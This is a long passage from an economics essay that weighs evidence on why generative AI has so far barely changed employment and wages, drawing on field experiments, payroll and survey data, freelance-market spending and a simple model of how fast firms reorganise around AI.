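An employee can start using AI to draft emails without asking anyone, but can't shorten a weekly meeting on their own. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) observed this difference among 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The researchers gave a random half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and video-meeting software. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

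Before the experiment, the workers averaged 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, though they replied to about as many conversations as before. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They also gained about four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email.

The 3.6-hour estimate attributes the entire saving to people who became regular users because they were given access, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. The 1.3-hour estimate is a better guide to what an employer would gain by simply handing out licences.

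Time in meetings didn't fall, even though people used Copilot most in meetings, where it could summarise the discussion and list what each person had agreed to do. Workers had spent about 5.2 hours a week in video meetings, and those with Copilot spent about 5 minutes more, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dillon and colleagues considered two explanations for why Copilot didn't change the time people spent in meetings. Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so people chose to do more in them, which would hide any time saved. Or people may have wanted shorter meetings but needed their colleagues to agree. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because time spent in recurring meetings didn't change either. Few of a participant's colleagues could have had Copilot too, since each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had one close colleague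 with it.

Two other results make the explanation less certain. Workers with more Copilot users around them didn't change their meetings any more than other workers did, although even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. Regular Copilot users also finished documents with several authors about 25% sooner, in nine days instead of twelve, but were no faster with documents they wrote alone. AI can therefore speed up some joint work without any new agreement between colleagues, perhaps by helping them keep up with each other's edits.

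Workers with access to Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another, and their firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Training and management are the obvious possible explanations, but the researchers had no data on either.

A firm may sometimes be able to remove the need for colleagues to agree by having one person do the work with AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a day developing ideas for real products. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one commercial employee. People working alone with AI produced ideas as good as those of pairs without it. AI also made researchers' proposals less purely technical and commercial staff's proposals less purely commercial.

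If that held in everyday work, the company could use fewer people at the ideas stage and avoid some coordination, but it would still need both departments to launch a product. The article also describes a laboratory study in which an AI outperformed people at its own task but made the team perform worse, because trust fell and coordination broke down.

### Costs that come before the gains

Reorganisation takes staff time before it saves any. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who handle 1,000 cases a month, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the work. Output falls to 900 with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are producing a better process, but output statistics don't count it. When they return to handling cases and everyone is 20% faster, output rises to 1,200, a third more than during the redesign. The statistics now exaggerate the improvement, because part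 of it is the return on the uncounted redesign work.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of the error in measured productivity, which dips and then climbs. They estimated investment that doesn't appear in company accounts, such as training and new processes. When a firm's stock-market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they attributed the difference to these hidden assets. With the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software counted, American productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The working-paper version gives 11.3% for the end of 2004, so the correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. They found a small but growing effect from AI at that time.

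Stock prices also reflect market power and investors' hopes, so some of the supposed hidden investment may be neither training nor redesign. The J-curve is also easy to misuse as a forecast, because low productivity growth is equally consistent with firms investing in a reorganisation that will raise productivity later and with a technology that isn't very useful.

McElheran and colleagues found that the early loss can be real and not only a measurement error. They linked Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 to records of American manufacturers' performance. Both surveys asked about technologies such as machine vision, and the 2021 survey also asked about AI use in tasks such as quality control, machine maintenance and sales forecasting. Neither covered generative AI, which arrived later. Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, those with AI use one standard deviation higher were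 about 1.3% less productive. In a separate sample, firms that adopted AI between 2012 and 2017 performed about 2% worse than they had before. Plants using AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which is consistent with managers rebuilding production and keeping extra stock in case something went wrong.

Plants at least 25 years old bore most of the losses. After adopting AI, fewer of them kept up management routines that had made them productive, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this explains about half of the productivity loss at old plants. But the effects multiply, so it is better to divide up the loss using logarithms, which gives a share closer to a third.

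These calculations use a much larger estimate of the loss, 68% at old plants and 44% across all ages. It applies to plants that adopted AI only because they had no shortage of AI expertise, about 3% of the sample. The method compares plants whose managers did and didn't report such a shortage. The two groups differed only slightly in how much AI they used, so any other difference between them would distort the estimate a lot. For example, managers who report no shortage may be overconfident. All the comparisons find a loss, but the 1% to 2% estimates are a safer guide to its size at a typical plant.

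Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than others in employment, sales and output per worker. Greater use of AI was associated with employment growth of about 0.8% over the four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. Younger firms gained the most. This comparison overstates AI's benefits because it leaves out any firm that the early losses drove out of business. The data also don't record when each firm adopted AI, so they can't show how long those losses lasted.

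The difference by age is a reason for caution in applying the startup experiment to older firms, because a new company has no established routines to lose. An office that adopts generative AI needn't buy robots or hold spare stock, so its dip may be shallower than a factory's. But it could also lose routines, for example if staff took problems to a chatbot instead of a weekly meeting. Any such loss adds to the cost of redesign, so AI must be better before a firm would find a new arrangement worthwhile.

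### Willingness to hand work over

A firm that knows where AI would help and can afford to reorganise still has to let AI do the work. Buteau summarises a 2026 working paper, *Delegating to AI*, in which Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. The startups averaged 16 employees, and two-thirds sold a product or service that included generative AI.

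Founders who used AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, 55% more employees to do the same work equally well. The median was 17%, and about 30% of founders said they would need nobody extra. The average was 91% at firms that had deliberately built AI into their workflows and 24% at firms where employees used it as they liked. These figures are founders' guesses, and those who redesigned their companies around AI may overestimate its benefits. Firms that integrated AI formally may also have had more work that suited it.

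Colaiacovo and Koning then asked the founders how likely they would be to delegate customer service to people, AI or both. The average answer was 74% for people working with AI, 42% for people alone and 39% for AI alone. The researchers also showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI handles customer inquiries. The optimistic version raised founders' estimates of AI's ability by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to use AI alone by about 4 points. Even founders with the same opinion of AI's ability still differed widely in what they would delegate.

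Sensible managers with the same beliefs can reach different decisions, so that spread may not reflect prejudice. Suppose a person's reply costs $5 and an AI's costs 50 cents, but AI mishandles five more inquiries in every hundred. Delegating to AI saves money as long as each mishandled inquiry costs the firm less than $90. A company with thousands of customers paying $20 a month would probably delegate, while one with ten large clients probably wouldn't. Founders in the survey said what they would do in one imagined case, so the results can't show how much their reluctance delays reorganisation.

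Employees may also hold back from using AI for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback affected their chances of a longer contract. Workers followed the AI less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and they performed worse as a result. They relied on it less even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only their likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. The problem persisted when the evaluator was assured of the workers' strong record. Workers feared that relying heavily on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

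Sorting images for a stranger is very different from a permanent job, where colleagues know each other's abilities, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, watching how staff use AI may discourage them from using it, even though a firm needs to see that use before it can redesign their jobs.

### Law, billing and managers' interests

People often blame slow reorganisation on liability, contracts, hourly billing and managers who protect their own positions. The best evidence for legal obstacles comes from particular occupations, such as American radiology, where the law and insurance rules usually stop hospitals from leaving scan reading to AI, however well the software performs.

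Other industries may face far fewer legal limits. Only about 1% of the plant managers in the 2021 survey named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards as a barrier to AI, compared with 12% who named a lack of expertise and 9% who named employees' attitudes. But a factory that uses cameras to spot faulty parts probably faces less legal risk than a bank or hospital. Because the question asked about unclear rules, it may also have missed managers who understood the rules but worried about being sued.

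The argument that hourly billing slows reorganisation around AI rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour for a lawyer who costs it $150, and a contract takes ten hours to review. The firm earns $4,000 and keeps $2,500. If AI cuts the review to four hours, the firm earns $1,600 and keeps $1,000, so working faster lowers its profit unless it can fill the other six hours with billable work. Under a fixed fee of $4,000, it would keep $3,400 after adopting AI. Hourly billing therefore gives a firm a reason to delay only if it is short of work. Even then, clients can move to a competitor with smaller bills, so the incentive to delay should be weakest where clients compare prices.

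Contracts can also slow reorganisation. A company that runs a call centre for a client and charges per member of staff would lose revenue by automating calls, at least until it renegotiated. The delay would depend on how long the contract had left to run, usually years rather than decades.

Managers have a motive to resist reorganisation if their pay or status depends on how many people report to them. Researchers could study how often they act on it by comparing how soon work is redesigned in divisions that reward managers for profit and in divisions that reward them for team size. Managers may also be slow because they are busy, as Cabot Bank's managers said they had been before they reorganised the upstairs cheque department.

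## What employment and wage data show so far

Total employment has barely responded to AI, and slow reorganisation is only one possible reason. Old routines, hourly billing and uncertainty about where to use AI give firms reasons to reorganise slowly.

### Wide use and small totals

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of their firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives said it had had no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% said the same about sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The cut that British executives expected grew from 0.8% to 1.4%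 within a year. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Employment records also show no overall decline. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for American firms with over 26 million workers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. In Canada, employment grew from November 2022 to December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for workers under 30, but also for people without a bachelor's degree, who are usually less exposed to AI than graduates, so AI is unlikely to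 explain the whole pattern.

At least five explanations could account for such small totals, and they predict different things elsewhere in the data.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Firms reorganise slowly | Workers save time but headcount hardly changes, except where work needs little rearranging |
| AI isn't reliable enough | Effects are small even where work needs no rearranging |
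| Demand grows | Output per worker and sales rise at firms using AI while headcount holds steady |
| Firms adjust through hiring | Firms take on fewer people, mostly young ones, while existing staff keep their jobs and pay |
| Measurement is poor | Results change with the data source, the measure of AI use or the comparison group |

More than one of these explanations could be true, but the surveys limit how much growing demand can explain. Executives put the average gain in sales per employee at about 0.29% over three years. If demand hadn't grown, a gain of that size would have cut employment by about 0.3%, so growing demand can't have offset much more than that. In computer programming, demand doesn't seem to have grown enough to prevent job losses. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in the industry has fallen in both France and the United States over the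 past two years, while the value the industry produces has risen.

Poor measurement is a more serious possibility. In the United States, 78% of the executives surveyed said their firms used AI, while a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of businesses did in December 2025. The two surveys ran at about the same time, so the gap must come mostly from how they worded the question and which firms answered. Brookings also warns that chief executives would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic.

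The same problem affects evidence that seems to point to slow reorganisation. In early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees for the Banque de France, the central bank. About two-thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31% of those reported that it had already raised productivity. In the four-country survey, only 11% of firms reported any effect on productivity, or at most about 16% of those using AI. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now less adopting AI than using it to improve organisation and performance. That may be right, but unreliable AI could also explain why many firms use the tools and far fewer report gains.

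### Danish workers who use AI

Denmark has the best data for comparing people who use AI with people who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and teaching. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so employment law probably doesn't explain why pay and hours have stayed steady.

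By then, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. Among workers whose employer did nothing, 41% had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one every day. Among those whose employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and provided training, 93% had tried one, 28% used one every day, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT's release, a method called difference-in-differences. This accounts for users already being better paid. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the gap was just as large before chatbots existed and didn't widen afterwards. The estimates rule out an effect of more than 2% on either pay or hours. Daily users and people who said they saved over an hour a day had no measurable gains either.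 Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also didn't change by more than 2%.

Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI where the employer had an AI policy, tool or training, compared with about 8% where the employer did nothing. For example, some teachers now check homework for AI-written text, and some lawyers write their organisation's rules on AI.

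Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers are absorbing AI by reorganising tasks rather than by changing headcount. If so, reorganisation has already begun and partly explains why total employment and wages have barely changed. But a teacher who now also checks homework for AI use has the same job with one more task. Cabot Bank made much larger changes when it split one department's jobs and merged another's, so the Danish results don't show how changes of that size affect employment and wages.

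The time savings seem to be evidence against the idea that AI isn't reliable enough, but they are workers' own estimates and may be too high. Almost 98% of chatbot users also said AI had made no difference to their pay, but those responses are consistent with official records.

The study's 2% limit is less strict than it looks, for two reasons. First, many workers in the comparison group also used chatbots. If encouragement alone raises the share who have tried one from 41% to 76%, the comparison captures only about a third of the difference between nobody and everybody using them, so a 2% effect at workplaces that encourage chatbot use could correspond to nearly 6% for full use. Second, the records stop in December 2024, and AI models have become far more capable since then.

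The one difference was that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, most noticeably into IT support and office work, where people can often choose their own tools. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, most of whom did not change occupation. Chatbots may have helped these users move, but can't account for the whole rise, because people often change occupation for better pay.

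### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

AI might affect hiring before it affects anything else, because a firm can leave an entry-level post unfilled, at least for a while, without redesigning anyone's job. American payroll data fit this. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. If it had grown by 10% in the exposed occupations too, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall at 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations have no comparable shortfall.

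Young workers already in exposed occupations weren't losing their jobs more often. Separations fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, while hiring of young people fell further in the exposed ones. Base pay barely differed between the two groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

A gap this large can easily go unnoticed in total employment because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and only about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations at the start. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, it would amount to little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

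The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth. The size of this gap depends on the comparison used, so how much of it is due to AI is uncertain.

| Data and adjustments | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 |
| The same, allowing for sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
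| The same, allowing for remote work | 15 |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates | 9 |
| The same, allowing for all three | 8 (could be chance) |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | 13 |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 (could be chance) |

Education is hard to separate from exposure to AI, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point estimate, which allows for education, is the better one. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the 18-point estimate is closer to the truth.

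The difference between ADP and the national survey is harder to dismiss. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also report that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

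Exposed jobs were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom alone should not have pushed it any lower, but it kept falling for more than three years. A study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, cited by Brookings, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They blame rising interest rates, which explain the start of the decline better than the widening of the gap since July 2025, long after rates had peaked.

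The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly have AI do the task from those in which AI mostly helps them. Young people's employment was about 10% lower for each additional standard deviation of use in which AI does the task, and this link weakened steadily with age. Use in which AI helps had no such link with young people's employment and went with slightly higher employment among workers in their forties. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

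In Denmark, young people's share of jobs also fell in several exposed occupations, by about 0.6 percentage points overall, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could account for at most about 0.14 points of the decline, less than a quarter.

The two findings are compatible if firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they were using it yet. AI would then be reducing jobs before it had done much of the work, and comparisons between firms that use it and firms that don't would miss the effect. In the executive survey, British firms that predicted AI would cut their employment expected about two-thirds of the cut to come from hiring fewer people. But a general slowdown in hiring would produce the same Danish result even if AI had no effect.

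### Freelance work, which firms already buy by the task

A company that pays a freelancer to write product descriptions has already separated that task from its employees' jobs, so it can give the same instructions to a chatbot without changing what anyone on the payroll does. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle to automation, AI should have affected freelance work sooner and more strongly than permanent jobs, whereas if the models weren't good enough, freelancers should have kept the work.

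Demand for some freelance work has fallen a lot. Chin and colleagues, using OpenAI and Upwork data, found that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for much less, gained about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Of the 63 kinds of work they compared, 43 either lost share where people used ChatGPT heavily or gained share where they didn't. The other 20 moved the opposite way, so direct use of ChatGPT explains only part of these changes.

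Earlier studies found similar results. Chin and colleagues cite Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the categories most exposed to generative AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Teutloff and others, which found that ChatGPT cut demand for writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24%.

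These studies track freelancers or job posts, so they can't show whether clients bought AI instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) can, because it uses customer payment records from Ramp, the business expense company where Stevens works. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of customers' spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

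Stevens then compared firms that had depended heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that hadn't. By late 2025, the most dependent firms had cut the freelance share of their spending by about 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points. Stevens calculates that the most dependent firms spent 3 cents on AI for each dollar they stopped paying freelancers. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, so "a few cents" is probably as precise as the data allow. Firms that had spent between half and three-quarters of their money on freelancers spent about 30 cents on AI for each dollar cut, although that estimate was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

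The real saving must be smaller, because someone has to use the AI. Suppose a firm used to pay $100 for an article, and an employee who earns $40 an hour now spends an hour producing it with $5 of AI. Payments to outsiders fall by $95, but the firm saves only $55.

The fall in freelance spending probably overstates AI's effect too. Stevens included only firms that were paying freelancers in the first half of 2022. Projects end, so many of these firms would have spent less by 2025 anyway, and the heaviest spenders could reduce their spending the most. Stevens acknowledges that their spending was unusually high at the end of 2021.

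However, finished projects can't explain why writing work fell so much faster than other work while video work grew. Freelance markets are therefore fairly good evidence that the models of 2023 to 2025 could do some paid work to a client's satisfaction, and that clients changed what they bought within a couple of years. This counts against the view that AI's unreliability fully explains why its overall effects on employment and wages have been small.

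Data from freelance marketplaces is much weaker evidence about what would happen to employees if their firms reorganised faster. Companies tend to outsource the tasks that are easiest to describe and hand over, and keep the rest. Even a firm that could redesign its jobs overnight might leave most of them intact, because separating the tasks would cost more than it saved. The data also doesn't show who does the work now. If a marketing assistant writes the product descriptions with a chatbot, the assistant's job has become broader but the firm's payroll looks the same.

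### Startups and the jobs they create

If reorganisation is the obstacle, young firms should respond to AI faster than old ones because they have fewer established routines to undo. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They used each startup's staff just before ChatGPT's release to work out what share of its tasks generative AI could do, then tracked employment through workers' LinkedIn profiles.

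Startups whose tasks were fully exposed cut employment by 8% within two quarters relative to startups with no exposure, and the reduction lasted until the end of the data in 2025. Cuts were largest where the founder could code. Most of the lost jobs were junior, and the reduction came mainly from people leaving, whereas in ADP's larger firms it came mainly from slower hiring. About half of those who left took around six months to find another job, and many moved to work that was less exposed and paid less.

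The 8% loss applies to a startup where AI could do every task, and hardly any startups are like that. The average startup in the sample had 31% exposure and about 11 employees, so its expected loss is about 2.5% of its staff, or a quarter of one person. That is only slightly more than the 2% effect that Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out for Danish workplaces. The two studies also compare different things, so the headline figures may make startups look more responsive than they are.

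The speed is also a little suspicious, because in mid-2023, two quarters after ChatGPT's release, the models were far weaker than today's and venture capital was scarce. But Gupta and colleagues found the same result when they left out technology industries, California and New York, and changes in venture funding didn't seem to explain it. They also report that exposed startups' code output rose by 64%, measured by contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. However, only a fifth of the startups could be matched to GitHub accounts, and the number of contributions is a poor measure of the code's value when AI writes much of it.

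New firms offset these losses. In markets more exposed to generative AI, the number of startups rose by 6% and their average size fell by 4%. Together these changes would mean about 2% more jobs, though Gupta and colleagues' direct estimate of the change in total startup employment is close to zero. The share of senior and managerial posts rose by half a percentage point.

Bena and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that in industries that use generative AI heavily, 20% more startups formed, startups began with about 25% fewer employees, and employment in new firms rose by 7%. The first two figures would imply a fall of about 10% in jobs at new firms. The mismatch is probably because the employment figure comes from Census data on all firms up to a year old, while the size figure comes from startups in a database of innovative companies. The estimated effect on jobs at new firms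 therefore depends partly on which firms researchers count.

Neither study can show whether startups hire fewer people because they organise work better around AI or because they make different things. Many of the new firms in Bena and colleagues' data sell AI products, which established companies may not want to make.

The rise in new firms' employment also excludes any jobs lost at older competitors. French cotton spinning became more productive mainly because badly organised mills closed. If AI works the same way, the job losses will appear at firms that never changed their jobs.

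## Can reorganisation keep pace with AI?

Established firms can catch up with AI by redesigning jobs, or they can lose customers to competitors that have already done so. Both take time, during which AI keeps improving. Whether firms are keeping pace depends partly on the measure used, because a firm could use a tiny share of what AI can do and still be only a year behind.

### A simple model of the gap

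The model here is an illustration with invented rates, since nobody has measured them. Let *P* be the amount of work that firms could usefully give to AI and *A* the amount they actually give it. Firms close the gap at a rate of *k* a year:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*(*P* − *A*)

If AI stopped improving, firms would close half the gap in about three and a half years with a *k* of 0.2, and in about eight months with a *k* of 1.

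If possible use grows exponentially at a rate *g*, actual use eventually grows just as fast and settles at a constant share of possible use, *k*/(*k* + *g*). If possible use doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons now do, *g* would be 2.31 a year. Firms would then use 8% of what AI could do if *k* were 0.2, and 30% if *k* were 1.

The slower firms would be only about 1.1 years behind, though, and the faster ones about half a year. This delay is the number of years since possible use was as large as actual use is now, which equals ln(1 + *g*/*k*)/*g*. If possible use doubled only once a year, the slower firms would use 22% of it but would be 2.2 years behind. Faster progress in AI therefore shortens the delay but leaves a larger share of AI's ability unused.

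The short delays depend on the assumption that firms always close the same fraction of the gap. This is hard to believe, because it means that when the gap grows tenfold in a year, firms reorganise ten times as much work as the year before. Other assumptions give much longer delays.

| Assumption | Delay if *k* = 0.2 | Delay if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible use doubles every 3.6 months | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |
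| Possible use doubles every year | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Possible use rises by the same amount every year | 5 years | 1 year |
| Firms can absorb only a fixed amount a year, less than AI adds | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

METR's doubling time is also a poor guide to *P*, because a time horizon doesn't measure economic value. Suppose each doubling of the horizon made AI usable for another 3% of all work. If the horizon grew tenfold a year, possible use would rise steadily, by about 10 percentage points a year. Starting from zero, possible use would reach 100% after ten years. By then firms would be using AI for 57% of the work if *k* were 0.2 and for 90% if *k* were 1. If they could never reorganise more than 4% of all work in a year, they would be using it for 40% and would need another 15 years to reach 100%.

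The straight line is probably closer to the truth than the exponential, because possible use can't exceed all the work there is. If so, how long firms take depends much more on *k* than on how fast AI improves.

### What the fast forecasts require

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to Silicon Continent. Anthropic has since outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports a possible loss of a fifth of white-collar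 jobs in four years.

The model can convert these forecasts into a required value of *k*. The table counts each lost job as one job's worth of work handed to AI, and it assumes that AI can already do all the work in question.

| Forecast | Rate *k* that firms would need |
|---|---|
| One in five white-collar jobs in four years | 0.06 |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years | 0.14 |
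| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one year | 0.69 |
| Most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months | At least 0.46 to 0.69 |

The same formula gives about 0.04 for AT&T's dial telephones between 1919 and 1940, 0.06 for electric motors in American factories between 1909 and 1929, and 0.55 for hybrid corn in Iowa. The figures for telephones and motors probably understate how fast firms can reorganise, because many owners had no good reason to buy the machines for much of that time.

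Amodei's five-year forecast requires firms to move more than twice as fast as they did with electric motors, but only a quarter as fast as Iowa's farmers did with hybrid corn. That is fast but not absurd. But AI can't yet do all the work of an entry-level analyst or lawyer to an employer's standard. If it could do only 60% of that work throughout the five years, the required rate would rise to 0.36. Suleyman's forecast requires firms to adopt AI about as fast as the farmers adopted hybrid corn, but the farmers barely had to change how they worked.

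The deadlines have also been moving. The earliest date in Amodei's original range passed in May 2026, and Fortune reported that in July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported Amodei's warning in late November with the five years still ahead. The original range runs until 2030, so events haven't refuted it, but the forecast can't be proved wrong if its five-year deadline keeps moving.

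In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out that Hinton was wrong only about how many radiologists hospitals would need, not about the technology.

### Why some researchers expect decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect AI's transformative effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". They compare AI to electricity and don't consider it weak. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they separate the development of models from the building of products, the time users take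 to learn them, and the changes needed in organisations and laws. Each has its own speed limit, so better models alone don't speed up the others. They argue that neither disappointing models nor breakthroughs should change how much people believe their thesis.

One of their examples is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But the example also shows that a delay can end quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The redesign meant that users didn't need to learn to choose a model themselves.

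Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent evidence comes from software engineering, where AI is especially capable and faces few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team has tested and will take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

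Those two figures are consistent if writing code used to take about a quarter of the effort behind a release. Doing that part eight times faster would raise output by 30%, and doing it instantly would raise it by only 36%. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so a quarter is plausible. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, though, because AI may write longer programs than people do. Each release may also contain more now.

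Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They rightly read this as evidence against mass layoffs, but after three years the slower growth would still leave about 9% fewer engineers than there would have been without AI.

Their claim that better AI won't speed up the deciding and delivering is less convincing. They write that teams can't ship important code without testing and understanding it because today's AI is too unreliable, but better models could remove that limit. They answer that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. That may be a good idea, but it makes slow change partly a policy choice rather than something predictable from how organisations work.

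The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train a model on the recordings, so theahura sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any ability. If that is right, deciding and delivering are also tasks that AI can learn. But the argument is about AI's eventual abilities and doesn't cover how many years firms will take to use them.

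Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes the same exception but adds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published by Mounk, Garicano says that AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but that the slowest parts of each process will hold it back. However many cancer drugs AI invents, each would still need years of clinical trials. Firms may also fail to benefit from the gains they have already made. A Chinese chief executive told Garicano that programmers were solving problems faster, then going home earlier or playing video games.

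Garicano argues that organisations need an accountable person to settle conflicts. The courts, company registers and professional licences that give people this standing took centuries to build, and AI has no equivalents. Building them could take a long time and slow reorganisation, though the delay would mainly protect managers.

### Point solutions and system solutions

How much a firm has to reorganise depends on how it uses AI. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish between point solutions, which fit into existing work, and system solutions, which benefit the firm only if it redesigns the work around them. In their examples, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, a bank can use AI to detect fraudulent payments without changing much else, but an online shop that uses AI to predict what customers want and ships it before they order has to rebuild its warehouses and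 its handling of returns.

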